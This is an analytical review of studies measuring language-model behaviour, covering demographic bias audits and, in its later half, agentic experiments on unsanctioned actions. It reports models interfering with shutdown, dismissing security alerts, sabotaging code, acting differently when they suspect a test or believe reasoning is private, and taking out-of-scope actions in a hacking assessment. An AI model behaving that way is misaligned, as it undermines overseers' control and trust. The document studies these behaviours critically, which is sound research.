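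A pair affects the gap only if the two applicants get different answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. In the table, positive gaps favour white-sounding names or men, and "split pairs" are those in which the Black-named and white-named applicants got different answers.

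| Model | Release | "Yes" answers (%) | White − Black (points) | Split pairs (%) | Men − women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91 | +2.12 | 5.8 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25 | −0.35 | 9.5 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48 | −0.61 | 3.8 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42 | −3.01 | 15.2 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52 | −0.16 | 3.7 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40 | −0.37 | 8.1 | −0.03 |
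| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 13 | −0.16 | 11.7 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44 | −1.04 | 9.2 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46 | −0.70 | 4.1 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58 | −0.40 | 6.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49 | −1.04 | 5.6 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78 | −0.14 | 7.4 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53 | −0.67 | 2.3 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65 | −1.60 | 5.9 | −0.67 |

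(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

Seven of the thirteen newer models favoured Black-sounding names and nine of twelve favoured women, after correction for the number of models tested. None significantly favoured white-sounding names or men. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused it. However, the study didn't test the effect of training, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is its only 2023 model, so the contrast may reflect that model more than its generation.

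Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, as one would expect if the same training had shifted both. But the correlation is only about 0.31 across the thirteen models with both figures, and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the newer models show no sign of a common pattern.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap looks similar in size to the human ones, but the model accepted 91% of applicants, while employers in the 2004 study called back fewer than 10%. The model said "yes" to about 92% of applicants with white-sounding names and 90% of those with Black-sounding names, an odds ratio of 1.3, compared with about 1.5 in the 2004 study. The model's gap looks larger when measured by rejections, since it rejected applicants with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often than those with white-sounding names.

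The average gap can also be small when many decisions change. gpt-oss-120b gave different answers in 11.7% of pairs, but the changes were split almost equally between the two directions. Some may come from particular names, and some from variation between runs, which Gao and colleagues didn't measure.

### Rating people or ranking them

Earlier audits disagreed about the direction of bias, sometimes for the same model. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that the question format could explain this. Fourteen models judged 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. They favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but placed some groups lower when ranking several side by side. Black applicants were rated 0.090 points higher on a five-point scale, and Asian applicants were ranked 0.067 positions lower.

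*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The study paired each of twelve profiles per field with 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each profile from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked profiles in sets of four, with ties allowed.

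When the four profiles in a set differed only in name, the models always ranked them equal. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties aren't specific to race. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to use sets of four profiles of different quality. They gave each racial group each quality level and each place in the list equally often, so any difference in average rank between groups should come from the names.

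They planned 36 contrasts, crossing three fields and three formats with four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each compared with white applicants, and women with men). None was significant after correction. The predicted reversal between rating and ranking in hiring was 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so the result does not rule out an effect of the size Lukk reported.

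Black-sounding names raised hiring ratings by 0.047 points (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's figure. The estimate was similar for lending and near zero for triage, so a small advantage in ratings is possible. For hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets to the original 150, and the combined estimate was +0.008 positions. An equivalence test ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions, which excludes one as large as Lukk's 0.067. The researchers decided to add the sets after seeing the first result, so this evidence is weaker than a test planned from the start. The experiment could reliably detect only ranking effects of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of Lukk's size there.

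The five models also judged Lukk's original aid requests. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was clearly different from zero. The reversal may depend on something about aid requests or on forcing the model to choose an order, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error. The study therefore supports the claim that list position can matter as much as a name, but not that it matters more. The direction of the position effect also varies. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four other models on choosing among four résumés, and the strongest résumé was most likely to win when it came last.

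Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false bias. After they reworded the instructions, Black-named applicants received an average rating of 3.01 and white-named applicants 3.43, but the test schedule had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker profiles. When compared on the same profiles, the new wording had almost no effect on the gap.

### How far qualifications move the answer

A gap between names is easier to interpret alongside the effect of something that should matter, such as qualifications. For fourteen jobs in India, Roy and colleagues wrote résumés that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Four open-weight models judged each version twenty times. The table shows for how many of the fourteen jobs the judgments changed in the expected direction after three edits.

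| Model | Removals: lower score | Removals: shortlisted less often | Additions: higher score | Additions: shortlisted more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 11 | 14 | 0 |

Removing qualifications nearly always changed the models' scores out of 100, but often didn't change their shortlist decisions. For a backend software engineer, MiniMax's average score was 72.0 for the original version, 59.5 with three qualifications removed and 81.2 with three added, yet the model shortlisted every version every time. The models also gave different weight to the same qualification. Removing experience with databases lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 20 points, MiniMax's by 8 and the other two models' by 4.

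If a model shortlists applicants who lack required skills, its yes-or-no answers are a poor test for bias. Nemotron's shortlist decisions, for example, rarely changed when qualifications were removed, but its scores differed significantly in 29 comparisons between groups in a test with names common in the United States. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. That difference is larger than the 4 points it deducted from the engineer for missing database experience. Roy and colleagues found no significant differences in the other three models on this test. They also found none in any model between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames.

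In Lukk's study of aid requests, the reason for the applicant's need had roughly ten times the effect of race or gender. Models favoured people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, over people who had lost a job through drinking. The size of the difference depends on which values of each attribute are compared, but the same pattern appeared across models and formats.

### Pain treatment

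In American medicine, Black and other minority patients receive less pain treatment than white patients, so a model trained on medical text might learn to do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, or 24 configurations when different reasoning settings are counted separately. They gave the models the same cases while varying the patient's race across four groups and sex across two. Six cases were written for the study, and 50 came from the existing Q-Pain collection. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others included a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioid treatment.

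After correction across the whole study, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point, and 237 of the 238 differences on Q-Pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is less precise. For 9 of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered an opioid to at least 95% of white men, which left little room for any other group to be offered one more often.

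Six differences remained under a less strict correction applied within each configuration. All six occurred when the prompt stated the patient's race, and in each, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more opioids, the opposite of the human disparity. The largest difference in ratings was 0.17 points. The choice of model mattered much more. A white man received the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

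Young and Matthews also measured how often an answer changed when they reran an identical prompt. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer more often than rerunning the prompt did, but only by a median of 0.5 percentage points. They didn't preregister either of their two studies, so the results are exploratory.

### What else a name signals

A name can suggest a person's social class, age or nationality as well as race. If a model's judgments differ between two names, the difference is an effect of the names. It is an effect of race only if the names don't also suggest differences in other relevant features, a condition survey researchers call information equivalence. Stating a feature can help. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave both applicants in a pair the same age. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from their names' associations with class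 and foreignness.

Results can also depend on which name represents a group. In the pain study, Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's when given only names. The study used two names for white men, and the other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. In an audit with one name per group, a reaction to "Greg Baker" could therefore have looked like an effect of race.

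*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with explicit labels, earlier conversations and African American English as signals of a user's race. It tested three models on requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average gap between Black and white users, while labels and dialect often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the gap depended on the signal.

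Tonneau and colleagues also measured how much each signal changed the answer to each question, compared with giving no signal. The shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same. Within the same racial group, the shifts from different kinds of signal had a correlation of only 0.66. The correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out bias, because it would stay high even if the model suggested a salary $1,000 lower to every Black user. But the low correlation between signals means that a result about names may not apply to people who reveal their race in another way.

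A model may also infer from a name that it is being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what each was for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the sets of applications that differed only in name as tests of fairness or bias. They said the same of 89% of the sets that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may have recognized the identical text rather than the names. They described only 2% of the sets with varied profiles this way, and none of the single applications. When the question listed "a test of fairness" as an option, the figure for varied profiles rose to 70%. It was 74% for similar sets with no racial contrast, so the multiple-choice question greatly overstated recognition.

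Models are probably less likely to recognize a test when they see one applicant at a time, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues, than when they compare applicants side by side. Lukk found that when models divided $10,000 among applicants, the average racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in name and $121 if they also differed in other ways. Models may have hidden a preference when the test was obvious, or they may have divided the money equally because the requests were otherwise identical.

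### Inferences from a changed price

The same problem arises with details other than names. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the regular price. When they asked the model to fill in missing details, raising a product's price led it to give a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product, and a later expiration date. As prices rose, the simulated shoppers' purchases first increased and then fell, whereas people in a survey of about 1,000 Americans bought less.

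If *u* stands for the details that the prompt leaves out, the model's answer at price *d* is

$$P(\text{buy}\mid d)=\sum_u P(\text{buy}\mid d,u)\,P(u\mid d)$$

In an experiment with people, the experimenter sets the price at random, so *u* has the same distribution at every price. The last term would then be *P*(*u*), without the *d*.

Suppose a shopper buys a $4 product with probability 0.6 if its rivals are cheap and 0.9 if they are expensive. At $6, these probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.7. If rivals are equally likely to be cheap or expensive at both prices, the increase lowers purchases from 75% to 45%. But if the model assumes a 20% chance of expensive rivals at $4 and an 80% chance at $6, purchases fall only from 66% to 60%. The measured price effect shrinks from 30 percentage points to 6, although the shopper's purchase probabilities for each combination of prices are the same in both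 cases.

One remedy is to state the missing details. Adding demographic information about the shopper improved the predictions, but Gui and Toubia found that too much detail made them worse. When they stated the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coke only if it cost no more than the rival, whereas real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. Mentioning a detail to hold it constant can therefore increase its influence.

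Their preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price was drawn at random and from what range. This reduced prediction errors in every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in purchase probability fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. Training that model on human survey data lowered the error further, to 0.13 without information about the experiment and 0.11 with it. The new instructions also told the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behaviour instead of as a customer, so part of the gain in the models without this training may come from the change of role.

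Both remedies have drawbacks in a name audit. Telling the model that the experimenter chose the name at random would reveal the test. Adding a line about citizenship or family background to a résumé would limit what the model can infer from the name, but could draw unusual attention to those facts.

Whether to remove these inferences depends on the audit's purpose. Gui and Toubia wanted to predict how people respond to a price alone. An auditor who wants to know how a hiring model treats applicants with Black-sounding names should leave the inferences in, because the model may make the same assumptions about real applicants. An auditor who wants to know why the model treats these applicants differently can randomize family background as well as the name, and state the background in only half the résumés. If the difference in treatment is smaller when the background is stated, assumptions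 about class probably account for part of it, although the extra line may also have drawn attention away from the name.

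## From judgments to actions

The models in the hiring audits answered questions about applicants, but their answers had no consequences. Companies also connect models to email, files and other software, where a model can itself send a message or dismiss an alert. A consideration that affects a model's judgment may have more or less influence on its actions in these settings.

### The whistleblower's dilemma

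One simple approach is to ask a model what it would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) did this with cases much like the billing fraud, in which someone witnesses a crime and knows the offender. It varied the severity of the crime over four levels and the offender's closeness to the witness from stranger to family member. The frauds, for instance, ranged from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered three yes-or-no questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" Each combination had 27 versions, for a total of 1,296 prompts.

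On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting a crime was right, and about as often when asked whether they would report it themselves. When asked whether people would report it, they answered "yes" only about half the time. More serious crimes raised the share of "yes" answers and closer relationships lowered it, in all six models and for all three questions. The effects were much larger for the predictions about people. When a best friend committed a serious burglary, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but predicted that people wouldn't, out of loyalty.

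The study concludes that closeness has a negligible influence on judgments of rightness, but this is hard to tell because those judgments were near the ceiling, where a small change in percentage can reflect a large effect. A fall from 98% to 92% divides the odds by about four, as does a fall from 60% to 26%. There is better support for the finding that models' predictions of their own actions follow their moral judgments rather than their predictions of what other people would do. This held even for a version of OLMo, an open model, that predicted people would report more often (75% of cases) than it judged reporting right (58%). That version predicted that it would itself report in 60% of cases.

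It is also unclear how well the models predicted what people do. Their predictions correlated strongly with the answers of four annotators, but the annotators judged whether someone *should* report each crime, not whether people do. And the models had no way of reporting anything, so answering "yes" to "Do you report it?" was another judgment. The study therefore compares three kinds of judgment and doesn't show what a model would do.

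### From an answer to a tool call

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, examined both the single-word answers and the actions of one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in the same set of conflicts. In each conflict, the model can protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms, for 252 conflicts.

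The researchers first measured the model's judgments by having it compare goals with each other and harms with each other, which gave every goal a score for importance and every harm a score for severity. These scores predicted 56% of the variation in the model's choices between goal and harm, in conflicts they had kept out of the fitting. So the considerations that influenced the model's comparisons also influenced its choices.

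Next, the model had to act on its choice by calling one of two tools (commands that run an operation in other software). If *w* is the probability of choosing harm, the probability of a harmful action is

$$P(\text{harmful action}) = q_0 + (q_1-q_0)\,w$$

where *q*₁ is the rate of harmful actions after a harmful choice and *q*₀ the rate after a refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager inserted each answer into the conversation themselves, so that they could also see what followed an answer the model rarely gave. They estimated *q*₁ at 0.98 and *q*₀ at 0.03. The answer almost settled the action, but this is an easy test of consistency, because the answer stood just above in the conversation and the model only had to pick the matching tool.

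The agreement weakened when they embedded 94 of the conflicts in fictional workplaces and changed how the model had to respond.

| Situation | Response | Harmful outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all facts in one prompt | choice between two labels | 37.5 |
| all facts in one prompt | a sentence describing the next action | 47.8 |
| all facts in one prompt | a tool call | 73.8 |
| mailbox, messages open, harmful option stated | several tool calls | 45.3 |
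| mailbox, messages open, harmful option not stated | several tool calls | 25.4 |
| mailbox, messages unopened | several tool calls | 2.8 |

The 2.8% figure is weak evidence of restraint, since in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, usually because it never reached a decision. Of the 16% of runs in which it did one or the other, about 18% ended in harm. The split between the two kinds of outcome is uncertain, because one of the researchers checked 30 of the automatic classifications and agreed with 25.

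These results complicate a claim in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply once models act as agents. In this experiment, asking for a tool call made harm more likely, but making the model find the facts itself made it less likely. The order of the conflicts was more stable. The model tended to lean most towards harm in the same conflicts, whether they were presented in a few lines of text or in a full story (rank correlation 0.69).

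A model can also act against its own judgment. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave models 248 scenarios in two separate conversations, one asking what a person in the scenario should do and the other putting the model in that person's place. Each scenario included some pressure to break a rule, such as a bonus for reporting a false figure, and had a twin without the pressure. In 19% of the scenarios that passed a screen, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct usually took the action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of their twins. The screen kept scenarios in which the model sometimes broke the rule, so 19% is not an overall rate. The effect of the pressure is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19 percentage points. A more precise estimate, based on token probabilities, was 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6).

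Part of the gap in the twins may come from the procedure, because the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately by giving a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes first, its choices moved back towards its judgment. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that, in 4,941 scenarios, reasoning didn't close the gap between the values models state and the dialogue they write. The two results are compatible, because a written dialogue can depart from a stated value in many more ways than a choice among two to four letters can. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the gap also depended on the training that followed the first, general stage. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed a gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same starting weights, did not.

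### Twelve features of a situation

These studies compare a model's actions with its verdicts. The largest experiment on what affects models' actions, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), leaves verdicts out and applies the logic of a conjoint experiment to behaviour. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, called environments. Each environment gave the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions the model takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. Examples include holding back a message or dismissing a security alert. Another language model used a written description of the behaviour to decide whether it had occurred.

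The researchers varied twelve factors independently of each other in nearly all the environments.

| Factor | What varied | Type |
|---|---|---|
| goal instruction | whether the standing instructions gave the model a goal | strategic |
| goal conflict | whether people's plans conflicted with that goal | strategic |
| threat | whether the model faced replacement, something milder or nothing | strategic |
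| oversight | whether a person would apparently review its actions | strategic |
| efficacy | whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose | strategic |
| reasoning privacy | whether people could supposedly read its reasoning | strategic |
| instruction on misalignment | from encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned actions | non-strategic |
| instruction on independence | from acting alone to always consulting people | non-strategic |
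| instruction on reasoning | how to think about the task | non-strategic |
| filler | how much unrelated material the environment contained | non-strategic |
| date | when the story took place | non-strategic |
| tag | the label the model should put around its reasoning | non-strategic |

The division between strategic and non-strategic factors comes from an argument about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. Strategic factors change how useful the unsanctioned behaviour would be to an agent with a goal. For example, such an agent has more reason to act if nobody will check and the action will work. Non-strategic factors play no such role in the argument. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the classification as a judgment call, and some factors could arguably go on either side. For instance,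 an agent that wanted to avoid replacement would have a strategic reason to follow an instruction against misalignment.

### Changes in rates

The study measures how each factor changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, and draws few conclusions from the rates themselves. If a model interferes with its own shutdown in 20% of runs, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the experimenter may have found a text that would push the model into almost any behaviour. Either could produce the same rate. But if the model interferes with people's plans just as often after the experimenter removes the threat of shutdown, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

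The same problem affects comparisons between models. A model that rarely interferes with shutdown may care little about its survival, or may just be reluctant to interfere with any process people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Comparing situations where interference could change the outcome with situations where it couldn't would help separate the two explanations.

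Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the changes with logistic regression and reported odds ratios. When they pooled data, they gave each combination of model and environment its own baseline and weighted each model equally.

The Bayesian regression starts with a prior distribution for each coefficient, here centred on no effect, and updates it with the data to give a range of plausible values. The prior keeps the estimates reasonable when a behaviour is rare, but it can't replace missing evidence. For example, GPT-5 behaved in an unsanctioned way in 678 of its 7,557 runs, but all 678 came from one environment, so the data from the other ten contain no cases to explain.

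### Circular analysis

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers rewrote them until some appeared, sometimes trying around a dozen changes. This risks circular analysis, which means using the same feature of the data both to select a case and to draw a conclusion from it.

Suppose that a threat to replace the model makes no difference on average to how often it takes some action. Because of quirks of wording, the rate is 30% in one version of the scenario out of ten and 2% in the others, and a version's rate with the threat is independent of its rate without it. An experimenter writes a scenario with the threat, sees a low rate, and rewrites it until the rate reaches 30%. She then deletes the threat to make a control. The control still has only a one-in-ten chance of a 30% rate, so its expected rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%.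 The threat seems to have raised the rate from about 5% to 30%, although it makes no difference on average. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a case selected for an extreme value tends to be less extreme when something about it changes.

Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing each rewrite on randomly drawn combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models. In the example, the experimenter would try every draft both with and without the threat and keep one with a high average. The high rate would then be equally likely to occur with or without the threat, and the bias would disappear.

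The researchers' protection was incomplete because they drew some levels more often to get more unsanctioned behaviour. Goal conflict was present in 75% of runs and the threat of replacement in 50%. Rewrites were therefore more likely to be tuned to those conditions, which could exaggerate their effects. The researchers acknowledge this as a minor limitation. They also published their main questions and planned analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose among results.

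### The share explained by strategic factors

To compare the two groups of factors, the study fits four regressions for each model: *A* with the strategic factors only, *B* with the non-strategic ones only, *C* with all twelve and *D* with none. Each gets a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted regression assigns to the observed outcomes, so a higher value means a better fit. Subtracting *D* from the others leaves the improvements *A′*, *B′* and *C′*. The share explained by strategic factors is

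$$\frac{A'-B'+C'}{2C'}$$

If *A′* = 60, *B′* = 50 and *C′* = 100, the share is (60 − 50 + 100)/200 = 0.55. The formula is the Shapley value for two contributors. The strategic factors improve the fit by 60 if they are added first and by 100 − 50 = 50 if they are added after the others. The average is 55, which is 0.55 of the total improvement of 100.

For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, and overall it was slightly over half, so the two groups of factors had roughly equal explanatory power. The researchers then sorted all 23 models into four groups by capability, measured mostly by the length of the tasks they can complete, and found no clear trend in the share. With only five or six models in each group, they could have missed a moderate trend.

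A share of 0.55 means that strategic factors account for 55% of what the twelve factors explain, not that 55% of unsanctioned behaviour is strategic. In a check on a few combinations of model and environment, a regression that added environment-specific features captured about half of the variation that any formula could have predicted, and the twelve factors alone often captured much less. The share also depends on the mix of cases sampled, as an average marginal component effect does. The experimenters gave models a goal in 89% of runs, so a modest effect of having a goal improves the fit only about 40% as much as it would if half the runs had included one.

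### Which factors mattered

The effects of single factors are easier to interpret. Goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions not to act against people's wishes, and instructions about independence had the largest effects. When goal instructions or goal conflict had a large effect in a particular model and environment, the effect was in the expected direction in 92% of cases. This suggests a general tendency in models rather than a peculiarity of one scenario. Threats and reasoning privacy had less consistent effects, and the effects of oversight were even less consistent. Filler was associated with more unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's, and almost no change in Google's.

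Whether the action would work made little difference to how often the models misbehaved. An agent that misbehaves to achieve something should do so less when the attempt is futile, so Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that prominent elements of the story drive the behaviour more than its expected consequences do. But they don't know whether the models understood that an action would fail. The conflict often took up several paragraphs of the simulated messages, while the clues about whether the action would work were subtler, such as a meeting in the user's calendar at which the information would come out anyway. A fair comparison would make the conflict and these clues equally prominent.

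### A benign explanation for a large effect

Goal conflict affected Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 most, and more capable models were generally more sensitive to it. Much of this effect came from one environment, in which a user asks the model to send an email objecting to a purchase. The study counts not sending the email as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but they often asked the user for clarification when there was one.

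Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the reasoning wasn't obviously misaligned, since greater tension between instructions can be a good reason to check with the user. However, the decision was urgent and the user appeared to be busy, so asking could have the same result as refusing. A careful assistant and one quietly protecting its goal would both ask, so the recorded outcome isn't enough to tell them apart.

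This environment is one of four in which the researchers thought it debatable whether the behaviour went against people's intentions or showed misalignment. In another, models had to review a set of files, and many failed to read them all. Llama 3.3 70B gave the supposedly unsanctioned answer there in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, which looks more like carelessness than strategy. Leaving out these four environments barely changed most results, but in the two more capable groups of models it greatly reduced the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict, and substantially reduced the strategic share. The apparent growth in sensitivity to goal conflict is therefore weak evidence that stronger models are more inclined to pursue goals against people's wishes.

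Other unsanctioned behaviour may have equally ordinary causes. UK AISI's post about the study gives the example of a model that deletes important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. All of GPT-5's cases came from one environment, where the researchers think some models were confused about the task.

### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test. This identification, correct or not, is called evaluation awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues searched for statements of it in models' written reasoning, where that was available. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it was in a test or an artificial scenario in 5% of the runs examined, and raised the possibility in another 25%. In one environment, it did one or the other in 69% of runs. Outside the Claude family, the few positive results were ambiguous or mistaken. These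 counts are a lower limit because a model may identify a test without writing that down.

The factors also affected whether models said they suspected a test. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflict raised the odds of such a statement by at most a factor of two, and oversight and efficacy had effects of similar size. This complicates the main results, because if a conflict makes a model suspect a test and the suspicion makes it behave better, the measured effect of conflict will be smaller than its effect on a model that suspects nothing.

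It is uncertain whether suspicion improves behaviour. Three of the eleven environments adapt simulated scenarios from Anthropic's earlier *Agentic Misalignment*, which reported that a Claude model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and the model may have been more likely to write about tests in runs where it was already inclined to be cautious. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating the effect in their own data but found the evidence too weak.

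### Scenarios built to elicit the behaviour

Random assignment makes the comparison between two versions of an environment fair, but it doesn't make the environment typical. The researchers selected environments in which unsanctioned behaviour occurred, after trying many in which it didn't. A threat might affect a model's behaviour in a tense, elaborate story but not in ordinary office work, or the reverse. With a few exceptions, the eleven environments also had to accommodate all twelve factors, which made them hard to design. They come from only six underlying scenarios, a small sample of the situations in which companies use models.

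The models in the study are no longer the newest, but later models also fail in constructed scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure by models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Case studies like these show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in normal use.

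Some evidence comes from tests designed for other purposes. In August 2026, Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported that UK AISI had found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 122 runs of a routine assessment of hacking skills, with seven models. The conditions were unusually permissive, with internet access and some safeguards switched off, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such actions occur in everyday use. It shows that unsanctioned actions can occur without a story written to provoke them. The count can't show which features of the situation led to the actions. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary those features one by one in the same assessment.

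## How much of a result comes from the question format

In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, asking for a tool call instead of a choice between two labels nearly doubled the rate of harmful outcomes. Researchers who used only one of these formats would have reported the resulting rate as a fact about the model. The instrument is the whole procedure that turns a response into a score, including the question format, the answer options and the scoring rule. To find out how much the instrument contributes to a result, researchers have to ask the same models about the same things in several ways.

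### Splitting a score into its sources

Psychologists have long known that a person's test score depends partly on the examiner, the choice of questions and the day. In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues published generalisability theory, which treats a score as one draw from all the measurements that someone could have taken. It estimates how much each condition of the measurement contributes to the variation between scores. This is easiest in a crossed design, where every model answers about every item through every instrument, several times each. The score is then a sum:

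$$Y_{moir}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_o+\gamma_i+(\alpha\beta)_{mo}+(\alpha\gamma)_{mi}+(\beta\gamma)_{oi}+(\alpha\beta\gamma)_{moi}+\varepsilon_{moir}$$

Here *m* is the model, *o* is the outcome or case it judges, *i* is the instrument and *r* is the repeat. Each term's variance is called a variance component. If some models recommend reporting more often than others in every fraud case, α has a large variance. If one model judges false billing to be more serious than the other models do in every question format, the difference belongs to (αβ). If it does so in only one format, the difference belongs to the three-way term (αβγ).

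Suppose two models judge a false invoice and a padded expense claim. On a rating scale, model A rates the invoice two points worse than the claim, and model B rates them equally. In a forced choice, converted to the same scale, A treats them as equally bad and B puts the invoice two points worse. Either format alone shows a two-point difference between the models. Averaged over both formats, each model puts the invoice one point worse, so the whole difference between them is three-way variance.

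The generalisability coefficient is the proportion of the variance in a model's measured profile that a new set of instruments and repeats would reproduce:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{moi}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n_i n_r}}$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of instruments and *n*ᵣ the number of repeats. More repeats shrink only the last term. The middle term shrinks only with more instruments, because asking one question a million times gives a very precise answer to that one question. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that always gives the same score to the same prompt. Its repeats agree perfectly, with a reliability of 1.000, even if a different phrasing would change every score.

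### Five ways to ask what a model prefers

The preference studies described earlier disagree about whether models make coherent trade-offs, but they also used different outcomes, models and instruments. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and models fixed and varied only the instrument. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of human oversight, using five instruments with five repeats each.

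In one instrument, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted such a choice. In two more, the model could collect points by accepting a worse outcome, and the outcome was made worse until the model stopped collecting. One of these described how bad the outcome was in numbers and the other in words. In the last instrument, the model stated directly how much of one outcome was worth how much of another.

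These scores have different units, so Hung standardized them within each combination of model and instrument. This removes any general tendency of a model or an instrument to give high scores, leaving only the pattern across outcomes. The table shows the variance components for the five models with complete data.

| Source | Variance | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9 |
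| instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7 |
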